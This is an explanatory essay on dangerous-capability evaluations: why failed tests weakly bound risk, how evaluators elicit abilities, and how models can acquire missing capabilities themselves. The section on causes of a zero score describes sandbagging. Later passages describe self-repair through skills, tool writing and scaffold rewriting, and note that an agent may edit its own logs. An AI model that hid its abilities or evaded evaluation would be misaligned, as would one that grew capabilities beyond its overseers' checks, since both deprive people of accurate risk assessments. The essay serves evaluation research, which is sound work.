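# Dangerous-capability evaluations of models that can acquire the capabilities they lack

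## What does it mean when a model fails a dangerous-capability evaluation?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack or helping an amateur make a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests before releasing a model and often during development, and outside organisations run others. If the model does not show the capability, the result is negative. The developer can then make an inability argument, which is that the model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing.

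OpenAI argued in this way in December 2024 about o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Under the company's rules at the time, staff rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or below with safeguards in place, and could continue developing it only if it rated high or below. Such limits are called capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must hold a model back or add protections. To test cybersecurity, OpenAI gave o1 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a competitor breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string of text. With 12 attempts at each challenge, o1 solved 46% of those at high-school level and 13% at both collegiate and professional level. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) reports these scores and rates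 the model's cybersecurity risk low, but also states that the evaluations "should still be seen as a lower bound for potential risks". That caveat is in tension with the low rating, which is a claim about the most the model can do.

A failed evaluation is hard to interpret partly because a model's performance depends on what people build around it. The model itself consists of its weights, the numbers set by training, which on their own only turn one piece of text into another. For the model to carry out tasks, engineers put it in a scaffold, the surrounding software that provides prompts, tools, memory and tests and determines how the work is divided. In 2024 METR, a research nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, used a very simple scaffold that showed the model a record of everything done so far, carried out the action the model chose, added the outcome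 to the record and prompted the model again. A model running in such a loop is called an agent. Developers can also change the weights after the main training run through post-training, which includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Elicitation is the evaluator's effort to get the model's best performance by any of these means.

### From a test score to a claim about risk

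*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, breaks a capability evaluation into four steps: choose a risk metric, construct a proxy task, elicit the model's capabilities, and extrapolate. As a harmless example, suppose a magazine gives a prize for its monthly crossword and worries that entrants will use an AI model to solve it.

The risk metric is the quantity the magazine cares about, say the number of prize crosswords a model would complete without a mistake in a year. The staff can't measure that beforehand, so they use a proxy task that resembles it, 50 unpublished crosswords by the same setters. For elicitation, they try different prompts, give the model a dictionary, let it check crossing letters and perhaps fine-tune it on old solutions. They then extrapolate from the proxy to the risk metric. If the model completes none of the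 50, and the next twelve prize crosswords are of the same kind, the staff can be 95% confident that its chance of completing any one of them is below about 6%, so the magazine can expect to lose less than one prize a year.

The 6% applies only to the set-up the staff chose. Suppose an entrant connects the model to a program that lists every word fitting a given pattern of letters. The calculation doesn't cover that set-up, and it still wouldn't if the staff had run 500 crosswords instead of 50.

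Such an argument can fail for reasons other than poor elicitation. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) name three assumptions that must hold for a negative result to be evidence of an existing model's safety. The first is that evaluators have thought of all the relevant routes to harm. The magazine tested whether a model could solve crosswords, but a model might instead guess the password to the page where the solutions are kept. The second is that the proxy is valid, meaning that success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. If the setters recycle old puzzles, a model could fail every unpublished crossword and still win by recalling published answers. The third is that elicitation was adequate. Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well, and they want regulators to require developers to publish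 the assumptions, defend them and submit the defence to outside experts.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A success needs much less support. Let *T* be the set-ups in which evaluators tried the model (the prompts, tools, numbers of attempts and fine-tuned versions), and let *U* be the set-ups in which people will use it after release. Write best(*T*) and best(*U*) for the highest score the model reaches in each. Evaluators measure best(*T*), while safety depends on best(*U*) lying below the threshold. One success in *T* shows that the model can do at least that much, and if users can build the same set-up, so can they. A failure in *T* gives an upper bound only with a further premise:

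best(*U*) ≤ best(*T*)

The premise is that nobody will find a better set-up than the evaluators did. The score cannot establish this, because the premise concerns set-ups that the evaluators never ran.

Successes can also mislead, but they are easier to check. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that the tasks in prominent benchmarks (fixed suites of automatically graded tasks) often leak into training data, so a high score may reflect memory. A faulty grader can also pass a wrong answer. An evaluator who suspects either problem can look for it in the transcript of the run, but can't learn from a transcript whether a model that failed would have succeeded with a prompt nobody tried.

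How well evaluators can supply the missing premise depends on whom they are worried about. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability at all, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached the optimum. Redwood Research includes an upper bound in its definition of a capability evaluation, and suggests justifying that bound for human misuse by comparing the testers' labour and skill with those of the people they stand in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more of both than the lone terrorists who might try to misuse a model.

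Barnett and Thiergart accept this reasoning in principle for misuse, if the evaluators have advantages that attackers lack, such as fine-tuning access or a version of the model without safety training, and if the company can prevent theft of the weights. They doubt that current evaluations meet this standard. Redwood Research restricts its analysis to stationary deployments, in which the model and its environment stay as they were when tested, because no team of testers can reproduce the work of the whole machine-learning research community, including what it will invent next year. So both would accept a careful upper bound on what a particular group can do with a particular model over a limited period, which is a much weaker claim than "the model cannot do it".

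### What evaluators do with a failure

Evaluators still have to decide when to stop improving the set-up. METR's March 2024 guidelines for this are meant to produce a score that represents what the model could do after a plausible amount of further enhancement, without the evaluator having to do all of that enhancement. Under them, evaluators improve the agent on development tasks as often as they like, then score it on separate test tasks so that the score does not simply reflect tuning to those tasks. In both phases, they read the failed runs and sort the causes into three classes.

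| Class of failure | Meaning | An example from METR | On development tasks | On test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An easy fix exists and works for nearly all tasks | The agent submits an answer without checking it, with plenty of budget left | Fix or patch every one | Fix and rerun, patch and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | No obvious fix exists | The model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept | Try in good faith to remove it by training or better scaffolding | Let the failure stand |
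| Tradeoff | An easy fix exists for this task but may cause trouble on others | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Fix at least the five most important types, or decide to patch | Let the failure stand, unless the evaluators decided to patch |

Some of these rules credit a model with tasks it did not complete. A refusal on ethical grounds counts as a spurious failure, because a small amount of fine-tuning is likely to remove it, and an evaluator is allowed to score the refused task as a success. This makes sense for a test of ability, since someone who steals the weights can fine-tune them too.

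METR uses "real" in a weak sense, for failures where nobody sees an obvious fix and it is unclear whether more elicitation would help. The cause may lie in the model, but METR allows that it may also lie in the scaffold, where the right tool would take a lot of labour to identify or build. In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, but not to rule one out. METR concedes in a footnote that another team trying 100 strategies might find one that yields large gains within a week. When a test ends with only "real" failures, the evaluators have therefore run out of ideas for improving performance, but the model may or may not have reached its limit.

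METR based the three classes of failure on its experience and had not tested by experiment whether they behave as described. It calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". METR's *Resources*, the collection that includes the guidelines, lists two ways the method may misjudge a model. It may underrate the model when evaluators mistake a fixable failure for a real limitation, and overrate it when they dismiss a real limitation as spurious.

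Later in 2024 METR tried the scheme on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with 77 tasks in areas such as software engineering, cybersecurity and research. Annotators picked out the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classed 78 of these mistakes (51%) as spurious, 68 (45%) as real and 6 (4%) as tradeoffs. It then took ten failed runs in which the agent had suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion, rewound each to that point, drew several alternative next actions and continued with the first that did not make the same mistake. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. Three of the other six failed because the agent began to repeat itself until its budget ran out. The sample is small and favourable, since METR chose runs whose fault looked easy to repair, but it illustrates the problem with counting spurious failures, which is that a run may succeed once its mistake is fixed or may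 fail because of another mistake.

### Gaps that people closed after the test

The best-documented case of a negative result that did not last comes from cybersecurity. In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that included tests of whether models could find and exploit memory-handling flaws in programs. In its buffer-overflow tests, a model had to supply an input that overran the space a program had set aside, making the program print a score it could not normally reach. The model received the whole source code and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models, averaged 0.05 on a scale where 1.0 is a full pass. The CyberSecEval 2 paper concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence.

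That June, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability-hunting team Project Zero, ran the same model in a scaffold called Naptime. It had a tool for browsing the code, a Python interpreter for calculations, a debugger for watching the program run, and an automatic check on whether an attempt had worked. The model could reason in writing and take up to 16 steps. Its average score rose to 0.71 with a single attempt per task and to 1.00 with ten. (The figures are averages with partial credit, so the original 0.05 does not mean, as Barnett and Thiergart put it, that the model exploited 5% of the vulnerabilities.)

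Extra attempts alone do not account for the jump. With the original prompt and 20 attempts, GPT-4 Turbo reached only 0.20, all of it partial credit. The scaffold also did not help every model. With 20 attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, scored 0.21 in Naptime and 0.19 with the original prompt. Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can benefit from a complex set of tools. Some of the gap had a more trivial cause. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, scored 0.26 in Naptime with 20 attempts, and up to 0.72 once the researchers added a one-sentence instruction to find and exploit a vulnerability.

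Gains were smaller on a second group of tests, in which the model has to make a program crash. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 in the original paper to 0.76 with Naptime and 20 attempts. Part of that gain came from a better crash detector, which on its own doubled the single-attempt score to 0.32. When the researchers removed an unintended easy solution from the test programs, the 0.76 fell to 0.55. They also cautioned against reading too much into even a perfect score, because every exercise was certain to contain a bug, while a large part of real security research is working out where to look. The original evaluation therefore badly underestimated the model's ability on these exercises, but it did not miss an ability to do a professional's job.

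METR met the same difficulty a few months later, this time before the result was final. In September 2024 it had roughly a week with o1-preview, the forerunner of o1. OpenAI's *o1 system card* for that release says the model struggled to use tools in a basic scaffold, but then matched the best public model when METR had it advise other models. Performance had risen substantially after a little work and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable, so METR reported that it "could not confidently upper-bound" the model's capabilities.

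METR's test of an early version of o1 went much the same way. In a simple scaffold, o1 seemed to do worse than a model already on the market. In an adapted scaffold, which chose among six options at every step, it performed about as well as people with two hours per task. Even then, METR judged around 70% of the observed failures likely to be spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. OpenAI had not told METR which tool formats the model had learned in training. METR did not regard the result as a good upper bound on o1's capabilities. The 70% estimate rests on METR's own untested classification of failures. The GPT-4o runs suggest that fixing the spurious failures would have let o1 pass only some of the tasks it failed, but an evaluator in METR's position cannot say how many.

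People fixed the failures of the older models GPT-4 Turbo and o1. Glazunov and Brand chose the debugger for GPT-4 Turbo, and METR's staff rebuilt the scaffold for o1. An evaluator worried about what people could get a model to do can at least ask who they are, how skilled they are and how long they will try, and then aim to outdo them. Barnett and Thiergart say that a system able to learn new capabilities autonomously should no longer be treated as having a fixed capability profile. If the model can find the cause of its own failure and write the missing tool, or train itself until it succeeds, it is unclear whose effort the evaluator has to match.

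## Why does a negative result say less about a model that can acquire what it lacks?

An inability argument depends on nobody finding a better set-up than the evaluators did. A model that can write programs, look things up or start a training job might build the better set-up itself, in the middle of a task. Self-repair is a model's gaining, by its own work, an ability it lacked when evaluators tested it. The case that self-repair weakens a negative result runs as follows:

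1. A negative result records what a model failed to do in the set-ups the evaluators tried, with the time and resources they allowed.
2. An inability argument needs the model to remain unable for as long as people use it.
3. Some models can gain, by their own work, abilities they lacked in the test.
4. Some deployments give a model more means and occasion to do this than the test did.
5. In those deployments, a negative result supports the inability argument only if the developer also has evidence that the model could not acquire the ability.

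The earlier notation, with *T* for the set-ups evaluators tried and *U* for those people will use, makes the change visible. Let *b* be the repair budget, meaning the time, computing power, money, data and access a model has for self-repair. Let *U*(*b*) contain every set-up in *U*, plus every set-up the model could turn one of those into by spending *b*. The developer now needs the premise

best(*U*(*b*)) ≤ best(*T*)

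When *b* is zero, this is the premise an inability argument already needed. As *b* grows, *U*(*b*) can only increase while the test result on the right does not change, so the premise gets harder to defend.

### Testing the premises

Premise 1 only describes what a test does, and evaluators accept that it applies to their own work. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) tested agents for autonomous replication and adaptation in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a study for METR. An agent has this ability to the extent that it can earn money, spend it on computing power, install and improve its own weights and scaffold on new machines, and change strategy when one fails. They built four agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave each 12 tasks. The agents completed only the easiest, such as finding a password in a file system, and METR judged them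 far from the threshold for this ability.

Three of the 12 tasks come close to testing self-repair. One was to write a new language-model agent, and another was to fine-tune LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, to handle longer texts. The third was to count the dogs in an image file, although the agents worked only with text. METR expected an agent to succeed by finding image-recognition software or by getting a person to look. No agent completed any of the three tasks. On the dog task, one agent decided to train an image recogniser itself, then made up the data set and access keys it needed. Another kept rerunning a script that failed.

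This was a more reassuring result than a plain failure, because the agents were bad at gaining abilities as well as at the tasks. METR still warned that its evaluations "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model", since other people could fine-tune the same model or give it better tools. It offered one possible example. The released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to be more helpful and less harmful, completed a few more of the tasks than a pre-release version, although that training had a different aim. (The scaffold for the older version also had to fit a shorter context, so training may not explain the whole difference.)

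Kinniment and colleagues at METR expected that bounds on a system's capabilities would become much harder to place once it could replicate and adapt. An evaluator would then have to consider what thousands or millions of copies could accomplish over years. The copies could fine-tune themselves, write better scaffolds, train successors, and practice specific skills such as bioweapons design. A test of their biology skills today would not cover what they had learned by next year. METR inferred this from the definition of replication and adaptation and had not observed it. The ability has since come much closer. Success rates on the UK AI Security Institute's self-replication evaluations rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. That rise is across successive models, so it does not show any one model improving itself.

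Premise 2 depends on how the developer words the claim. "This model, with these tools, could not do the task in July" stays true even if the model later acquires the abilities it lacked, but it is too weak to justify leaving the model in use until December. Redwood Research avoids the problem by restricting its analysis to stationary deployments. For deployments that change, it suggests dividing the period of use into stationary intervals, with a new evaluation whenever scaffolds or training methods have advanced, provided the software stays secure on the developer's servers. This works well for changes that come from outside, such as a newly published fine-tuning method, because the developer can read the publication too. But a model that writes tools and keeps them changes the deployment from within, so it could gain an ability and use it between evaluations.

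Barnett and Thiergart make the same point about the model instead of the deployment when they remark that such a model has no fixed capability profile. They add that a model may be partly competent at several skills that a dangerous task requires, and that evaluators cannot easily predict whether it could pick up the rest through in-context learning, which means learning from material in its prompt without any change to its weights. Even a model that narrowly fails every component might reach the necessary level this way. Barnett and Thiergart do not estimate how often that happens, so their argument shows only that it is possible.

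Whether premise 3 is true is an empirical question. Researchers have shown that agents can improve their own software and train small open models, but they have shown much less about frontier models and dangerous tasks. Premise 4 is true of only some deployments, depending on what self-repair requires.

### Three causes of the same score

A model may score zero because it hid its ability, because the evaluators failed to bring it out, or because it had none. Each cause needs a different remedy, but the evaluator can't tell the cause from the score alone.

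UK AISI found that models can sometimes sandbag, or hide an ability in a test, when a prompt tells them to, but in data running to 2025 it had seen no evidence of a model attempting this spontaneously. METR (2024) mentions the worry that a company might also adjust a model to fail an evaluation's specific tasks while the model keeps most of the relevant ability. The usual remedy is to train the model on similar tasks with a reward for full effort. Redwood Research thinks this would probably take few examples, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule to learn. To check whether the remedy works, researchers can build a model that underperforms on purpose and see whether training restores its performance, but this check can recover only performance that somebody has already observed.

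When a model has the ability but the evaluation did not elicit it, the evaluator needs a better prompt or scaffold, or a closer look at where the run went wrong. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly failed before it obtained the thing it was meant to reuse later in the task. This at first made it look poor at reuse, which the runs had hardly tested. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to detect skills that a model has but does not use. The researchers ask a model to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, whose heights it can measure only inexactly but any number of times. Separately, they test how well it estimates the height of a single block. They use its skill at such subtasks to predict how high a tower it should manage, then compare that with the tower it builds. A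 shortfall means that the model did not make full use of its abilities.

Better prompting and training against sandbagging will not reveal an ability that a model lacks but could acquire. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues give the example of GPT-4 adding two six-digit numbers. The model may be unable to do the sum itself, but if it can browse the web, it can open a calculator. They therefore distinguish what a system can do with the resources it has from what it can do after obtaining others. The difference depends largely on what people connect the system to, and they recommend auditing any proposal to expand that access. An evaluator who has ruled out sandbagging and elicited the model well may correctly report that it cannot add six-digit numbers, but the report becomes misleading once somebody gives the model a browser.

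The line between bringing out an ability and teaching it is not always sharp. Fine-tuning a model on the dangerous task itself may give it a skill it never had. Redwood Research remarks that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn to misbehave whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt. Success after such training shows that someone with that data could get the skill from the model, but not whether the model had it before.

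### An invented task with ten steps

A task with many steps shows how far a score can move when only a few abilities are missing. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, all of which must succeed. A model manages eight of them 95% of the time and the other two 5% of the time. Its chance of completing the whole task is

0.95⁸ × 0.05² ≈ 0.17%

An evaluator who ran the task 100 times would have about an 85% chance of seeing no successes. A hundred failures would justify 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3%, and that is correct for the model as tested.

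Suppose the model finds a way to succeed at one of the weak steps 80% of the time. Its chance of completing the task rises to about 2.7%, which is still within the evaluator's bound. If it raises both weak steps to 80%, the chance rises to about 42%. Improving only the strong steps would barely help, because even with all eight at 100%, the two weak steps would limit the chance to 0.25%.

The repairs may fail. If each works half the time and they are independent, both work in a quarter of cases, one works in half, and neither works in a quarter, so the expected success rate is about 12%. If both weak steps have a common cause, such as the lack of a debugger, one repair may fix both or neither. The expected success rate then rises to about 21%, even though each repair is no more likely to work. An evaluator who estimates the chance of each repair separately and multiplies them would therefore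 underestimate the success rate when the weak steps share a cause.

The end-to-end score does not show how many steps a model would have to fix to succeed. A model that managed each of the ten steps about 53% of the time would also complete the task 0.17% of the time, but raising two of its steps to 80% would bring it only to about 0.4%. The evaluator has to look at the separate steps to tell these two models apart.

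Real tasks don't divide neatly into steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) discusses tests by Phuong and colleagues (2024), who split tasks into milestones and started the agent ten times from a prepared state at each one. On the task "Implement paper", two Google models failed all ten unguided runs at each of the four milestones. Phuong and colleagues combined these results to put the chance of completing the task below one in 2,700. The bound is so low because it is the product of several small numbers. If acquiring a missing capability raised one of them close to one, that number would barely lower the product. The prepared states may also differ from those an agent reaches by itself, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites a finding by Højmark and colleagues (2024) that estimates from milestones can understate the success rate of complete runs.

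### What self-repair needs

Either weak step improves only if several things go right. In the example of the magazine that worried about its crossword prize, suppose the model failed all 50 test puzzles because it was bad at finding words to fit a pattern of letters, but could write a program that finds them.

| Condition | How the model meets it | A setting without it |
|---|---|---|
| It notices the gap | Answers clash at the crossing squares, and it traces the clash to poor word-finding | It submits the grid without checking |
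| A route exists | It can write the program and download a word list | It has no word list and no way to get one |
| It has a repair budget | It can run code and has an hour to spare | The software allows one short reply and no code |
| It gets a signal of success | It tries the program on old puzzles with published solutions | It has nothing to compare the program's output with |
| It has a reason to try | The entrant asked for a complete grid | The entrant asked for a quick guess at one clue |
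| The gain lasts long enough | The program stays on disk until the puzzle is finished | The software deletes all files after each reply |

If a setting lacks any one of these, the model never comes to use a working program there, so it performs as it did in the test. In the ten-step task, the chance of repair falls to zero and the success rate returns to 0.17%. Self-repair then gives no reason to doubt the negative result, but the result still depends on the assumption that users won't find a better set-up themselves, and it holds only for that setting. A company that offers the model as a chat service, with no code execution and no memory, can rely on the 50 failures. It can't rely on them for a product that runs the same weights as an agent with its own file storage, and still less for judging what someone who has stolen the weights could do.

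Self-repair also requires all six conditions to hold at once. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, self-repair would work only about 53% of the time.

The agents that METR tested in 2023 often failed to notice what they lacked. They frequently misread their own errors, concluding, for example, that their credentials were invalid when the mistake was in their code. One agent ended more than half of its uncompleted tasks in a loop, repeating itself without trying a new way to find the fault, and a larger budget does not help an agent in that state.

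A false signal of success can also stop self-repair. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026), models wrote programs to play video games and tests to judge those programs. In all 35 pairings of a model with a game that produced valid results, the final program scored at least 0.70 on the model's own tests. Yet 15 of the 35 programs played worse than a random player, and six of those got the lowest possible score at Pong. A model relying on such tests would stop improving because nothing would appear to need fixing. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists this among the failures researchers have found in self-evolving systems. Evaluators can take less reassurance from this failure when the task itself shows whether the agent succeeded. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the agent either finds the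 hidden string or does not, and an attempt to break into a real system has a similarly clear outcome.

Gains can also fail to last. The same survey reports that adapting a system to new tasks can degrade abilities it had before, and *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) proposes a method for preventing this in agents that keep changing themselves. In the ten-step task, a model would do worse than before if it raised a weak step to 80% but its eight strong steps fell from 95% to 60%. This matters less for a single attack, which needs the new ability only until the attack ends, than for an agent that has to support itself for months and must keep its old abilities too.

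### The objection that agentic tests already allow for repair

Many evaluations run the model as an agent that can write and execute code. If it lacks a tool, it can build one during the run, and the score reflects that. One might conclude that evaluators already measure self-repair and that a negative result reflects it.

A negative result covers only what the model can acquire within the test's budget. Deployment can allow a much larger budget, and the result doesn't show what the model could do with the difference. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, and METR had roughly a week with o1-preview. Customers may use a model for months. They may also give it money, private data or a memory that carries over between tasks, while a test typically starts every run afresh. *Self-Improvements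 in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, asks researchers who evaluate self-improving agents to state what persists between interactions, which feedback drives the changes and what budget limits the agent. Without this information, nobody can tell which deployments a negative result covers.

Even a harmless token limit can produce a negative result. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), one model passed only 1 of 48 runs on construction tasks when it could produce at most 115,000 tokens, because it used them up before writing anything. With twice as many tokens, it passed 32 of 62. In four control runs, the instructions still stated the old limit but the software enforced the new one. The model passed all four, which indicates that the enforced limit, not the stated one, made the difference.

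A larger budget helps some models much more than others. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested two models at low and high reasoning effort on 161 general tasks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 32.3% to 55.9%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose only from 57.8% to 60.2%. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, rose with spending, but more expensive runs were not necessarily better on a defensive security benchmark.

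Raising a model's token limit sometimes barely improves its results. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) simulated a range of limits and found that a much larger one brought one model a negligible improvement, even though the model had hit its limit in about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed. The model may have been using its tokens unproductively. The objection has some force in a case like this, because results that have already reached a plateau may be good evidence of how the model would perform with a somewhat larger limit.

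These experiments show that a score can depend heavily on the budget, and that the score at a single budget isn't enough to tell how heavily. None of them shows a model acquiring an ability it lacked. Repeated attempts can also produce a success without any repair. The unrepaired model in the ten-step example has a 0.17% chance of completing the task on each attempt, so if the setting allowed 1,000 attempts, it would have about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once.

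Redwood Research suggests that even a generous test might miss what a model can learn over a long period. Some future model might be able to learn over a month of use because its ability to learn over several days carries over to longer periods, even though it was never trained at the longer length. Developers might then have no way to train the model to display this ability in an evaluation. A test lasting a few days would measure the model before it had done most of its learning.

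### The objection that a model might not want to improve itself

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, law professor Salib (2024) disputes the condition that a model has a reason to try to acquire what it lacks. He argues that a capable AI with goals of its own would have the same reasons as people to fear a more capable successor, which might pursue different goals and would be better at achieving them. He notes that an AI's fears and wants can be taken as metaphor.

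Passing on the original objective would not solve the problem, because a system can learn in training to value something that was only correlated with the objective. Salib imagines an AI that was trained to make paper clips and came to value bending metal. It trains a successor on the same objective, but the successor learns to value casting metal, so the two AIs are now obstacles to each other. An AI that retrains its own weights runs the same risk, since the retrained version may no longer share the original's values.

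Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back from self-improvement depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning an improved system with its present goals. He thinks it will most likely learn to recognise the risk first and to align an improved system last, because most people can follow the argument for the risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI that developed in this order would wait to improve itself until it had solved alignment.

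A human user can supply the reason that Salib's AI lacks. Someone who wants a cyberattack carried out can tell a model to find out why its attempts fail and to build or train whatever is missing. METR gave its agents a similar instruction in 2023, asking them to fine-tune LLaMA-7B. Salib calls narrow systems that people use to improve AI a serious danger, but he does not count their work as self-improvement, because people direct it. This distinction makes little difference to an evaluator, since the tested model gains the ability either way.

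A model might refuse the instruction, but a developer who counts on refusal is making a claim about what the model is inclined to do rather than an inability argument. The failed test is no evidence for that claim. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators already discount refusals when they score a capability test.

Salib's argument also applies less to small repairs. When he posted a shorter version on the AI Alignment Forum, commenters objected that an AI could add a calculator or a search engine, use faster processors or train narrow helper systems without putting its goals at much risk. Salib agreed that some improvements carry less risk, but replied that they seem less likely to transform what the system can do. That may be true of the system's abilities as a whole, but a particular dangerous task can require a much smaller change. In the ten-step example, repairing two steps raised the success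 rate from 0.17% to 42%.

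## What can a model acquire while its weights stay the same?

A model's weights are frozen when no further training changes them. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that self-improving systems have mostly rewritten what surrounds the model, such as its prompts or its code. A few, including the one in *SIA* (2026), also update the weights.

Without training, a model can gain an ability in five main ways.

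| Route | What changes | How long the gain lasts | Access the model needs | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading material during a task | The text in the model's context | Until the session ends | Documents or a search tool | The pages and files it opened, in the transcript |
| Keeping notes and skills | Stored text and scripts that the model can load later | As long as the files survive and the model opens them | Storage that carries over between sessions | The files and their edit history |
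| Writing tools | The programs the model can run | For one task, or longer if the model saves the program | Permission to write and run code | The program and the commands that called it |
| Rewriting its scaffold | The software that prompts the model, manages its memory and divides the work | Until someone restores the old version | Write access to its own code and a way to restart it | Changed code, which an investigator can compare with the original if a copy exists |
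| Using another model | Which model does part of the work | While the access lasts | A network connection and usually an account, or a copy of the other model to run | The requests it sent, which an outside provider also sees |

The records are useful only if somebody stores them where the agent can't edit them, because an agent that can edit its own files may be able to edit its logs too.

### Reading instructions and writing them

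The simplest way for a model to acquire a capability is to read instructions. Researchers often package these as skills, which are folders of written guidance for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts and reference files. *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark that pairs tasks with skills written by people, reports that these skills raised success rates by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points in three combinations of model and agent software. An evaluator who tested these agents only without the skills would have underestimated their success rates with skills by that amount.

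The gain depended on people having written the right instructions and put them where the agent could easily find them. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), an agent running Anthropic's Claude loaded skills 62% of the time when the relevant ones were already in its environment. When it had to search for them among about 34,000 others, it loaded skills 44% of the time and its success rate dropped to 40.1%. Instructions can also be too long. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that focused guidance of moderate length raised success on SkillsBench by 18.8 points, while exhaustive documentation lowered it by 2.9 points.

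Self-repair is harder when the model has to write the instructions itself. In *SkillsBench*, one agent wrote skills for a task, and a fresh agent then attempted the task in a separate session with those skills but none of the first agent's reasoning. Success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills.

Notes can do much better when an agent has tested them. In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), one agent improved the skills of another, and both ran the same OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna. The first agent read the records of the second agent's attempts, looked for the cause of each failure, revised the skill and tested the revision. A separate reviewer rejected revisions that made no real change or that the second agent never opened. The first agent followed a written procedure, itself a skill, which the system had already revised in the same way.

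| Skills available on 83 SkillsBench tasks | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the agent in one go | 42.9% |
| Written by people | 56.4% |
| Revised by the agent, using the original procedure | 55.9% |
| Revised by the agent, using the improved procedure | 60.7% |

The revised skills brought the pass rate to 30.5% on 19 tasks that the agent had not solved either alone or with human-written skills. This is close to self-repair in the strict sense, since the new successes came from the model's own work. Success also depended on the repair budget. On a subset of tasks where the method was already known to help, the pass rate was 12.5% without a skill, 47.5% when the agent could try one revision and 82.5% when it could try eight.

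The gains varied by subject. The pass rate rose from 36% to 92% in mathematics but fell from 28.9% to 26.7% in finance. In cybersecurity it stayed at 51.4%, although human-written skills raised it to 68.6%. There were only seven cybersecurity tasks, so a single task could account for most of that increase. The method also requires an automatic way to score each attempt, and Tao and colleagues limit their claims to subjects that have one. The contrast with the untested notes suggests that a reliable signal of success matters more than the ability to store text.

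### Writing tools and rewriting the scaffold

An agent that can run code can often make the tools it lacks. In *Live-SWE-agent* (2025), an agent that fixes software starts with little more than a command line, then writes scripts as it works and uses them as tools. These scripts add to a scaffold that people designed, but an agent with write access to the scaffold's code can also change the design.

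In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much a coding agent could improve by rewriting its own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are out of reach in practice, so the researchers let the agent make a change and then measured whether it had helped.

They started with one agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each of 80 rounds went as follows:

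1. The system picked a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The parent read the logs of its own test runs and proposed a new feature for itself.
3. It wrote the feature into a copy of its own code, which became a new agent.
4. The system tested the new agent on coding tasks and added it to the archive if it could still edit code.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all the changes while its weights stayed the same. The researchers measured the results on SWE-bench, where agents fix reported problems in real Python projects, and on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages.

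| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet put in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with OpenAI's o3-mini put in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, using the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

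The last four rows make it unlikely that the agent had merely fitted itself to one model or one set of questions. Its changes were ordinary engineering. It learned to view a file by line, to replace a single string instead of rewriting the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

The full system outperformed two controls, each of which removed one part of the design. In the first, the original agent made every change, so the agent making the changes never improved. Scores rose early and then levelled off. In the second, the system kept only the latest working version instead of an archive, and a bad change made later progress harder.

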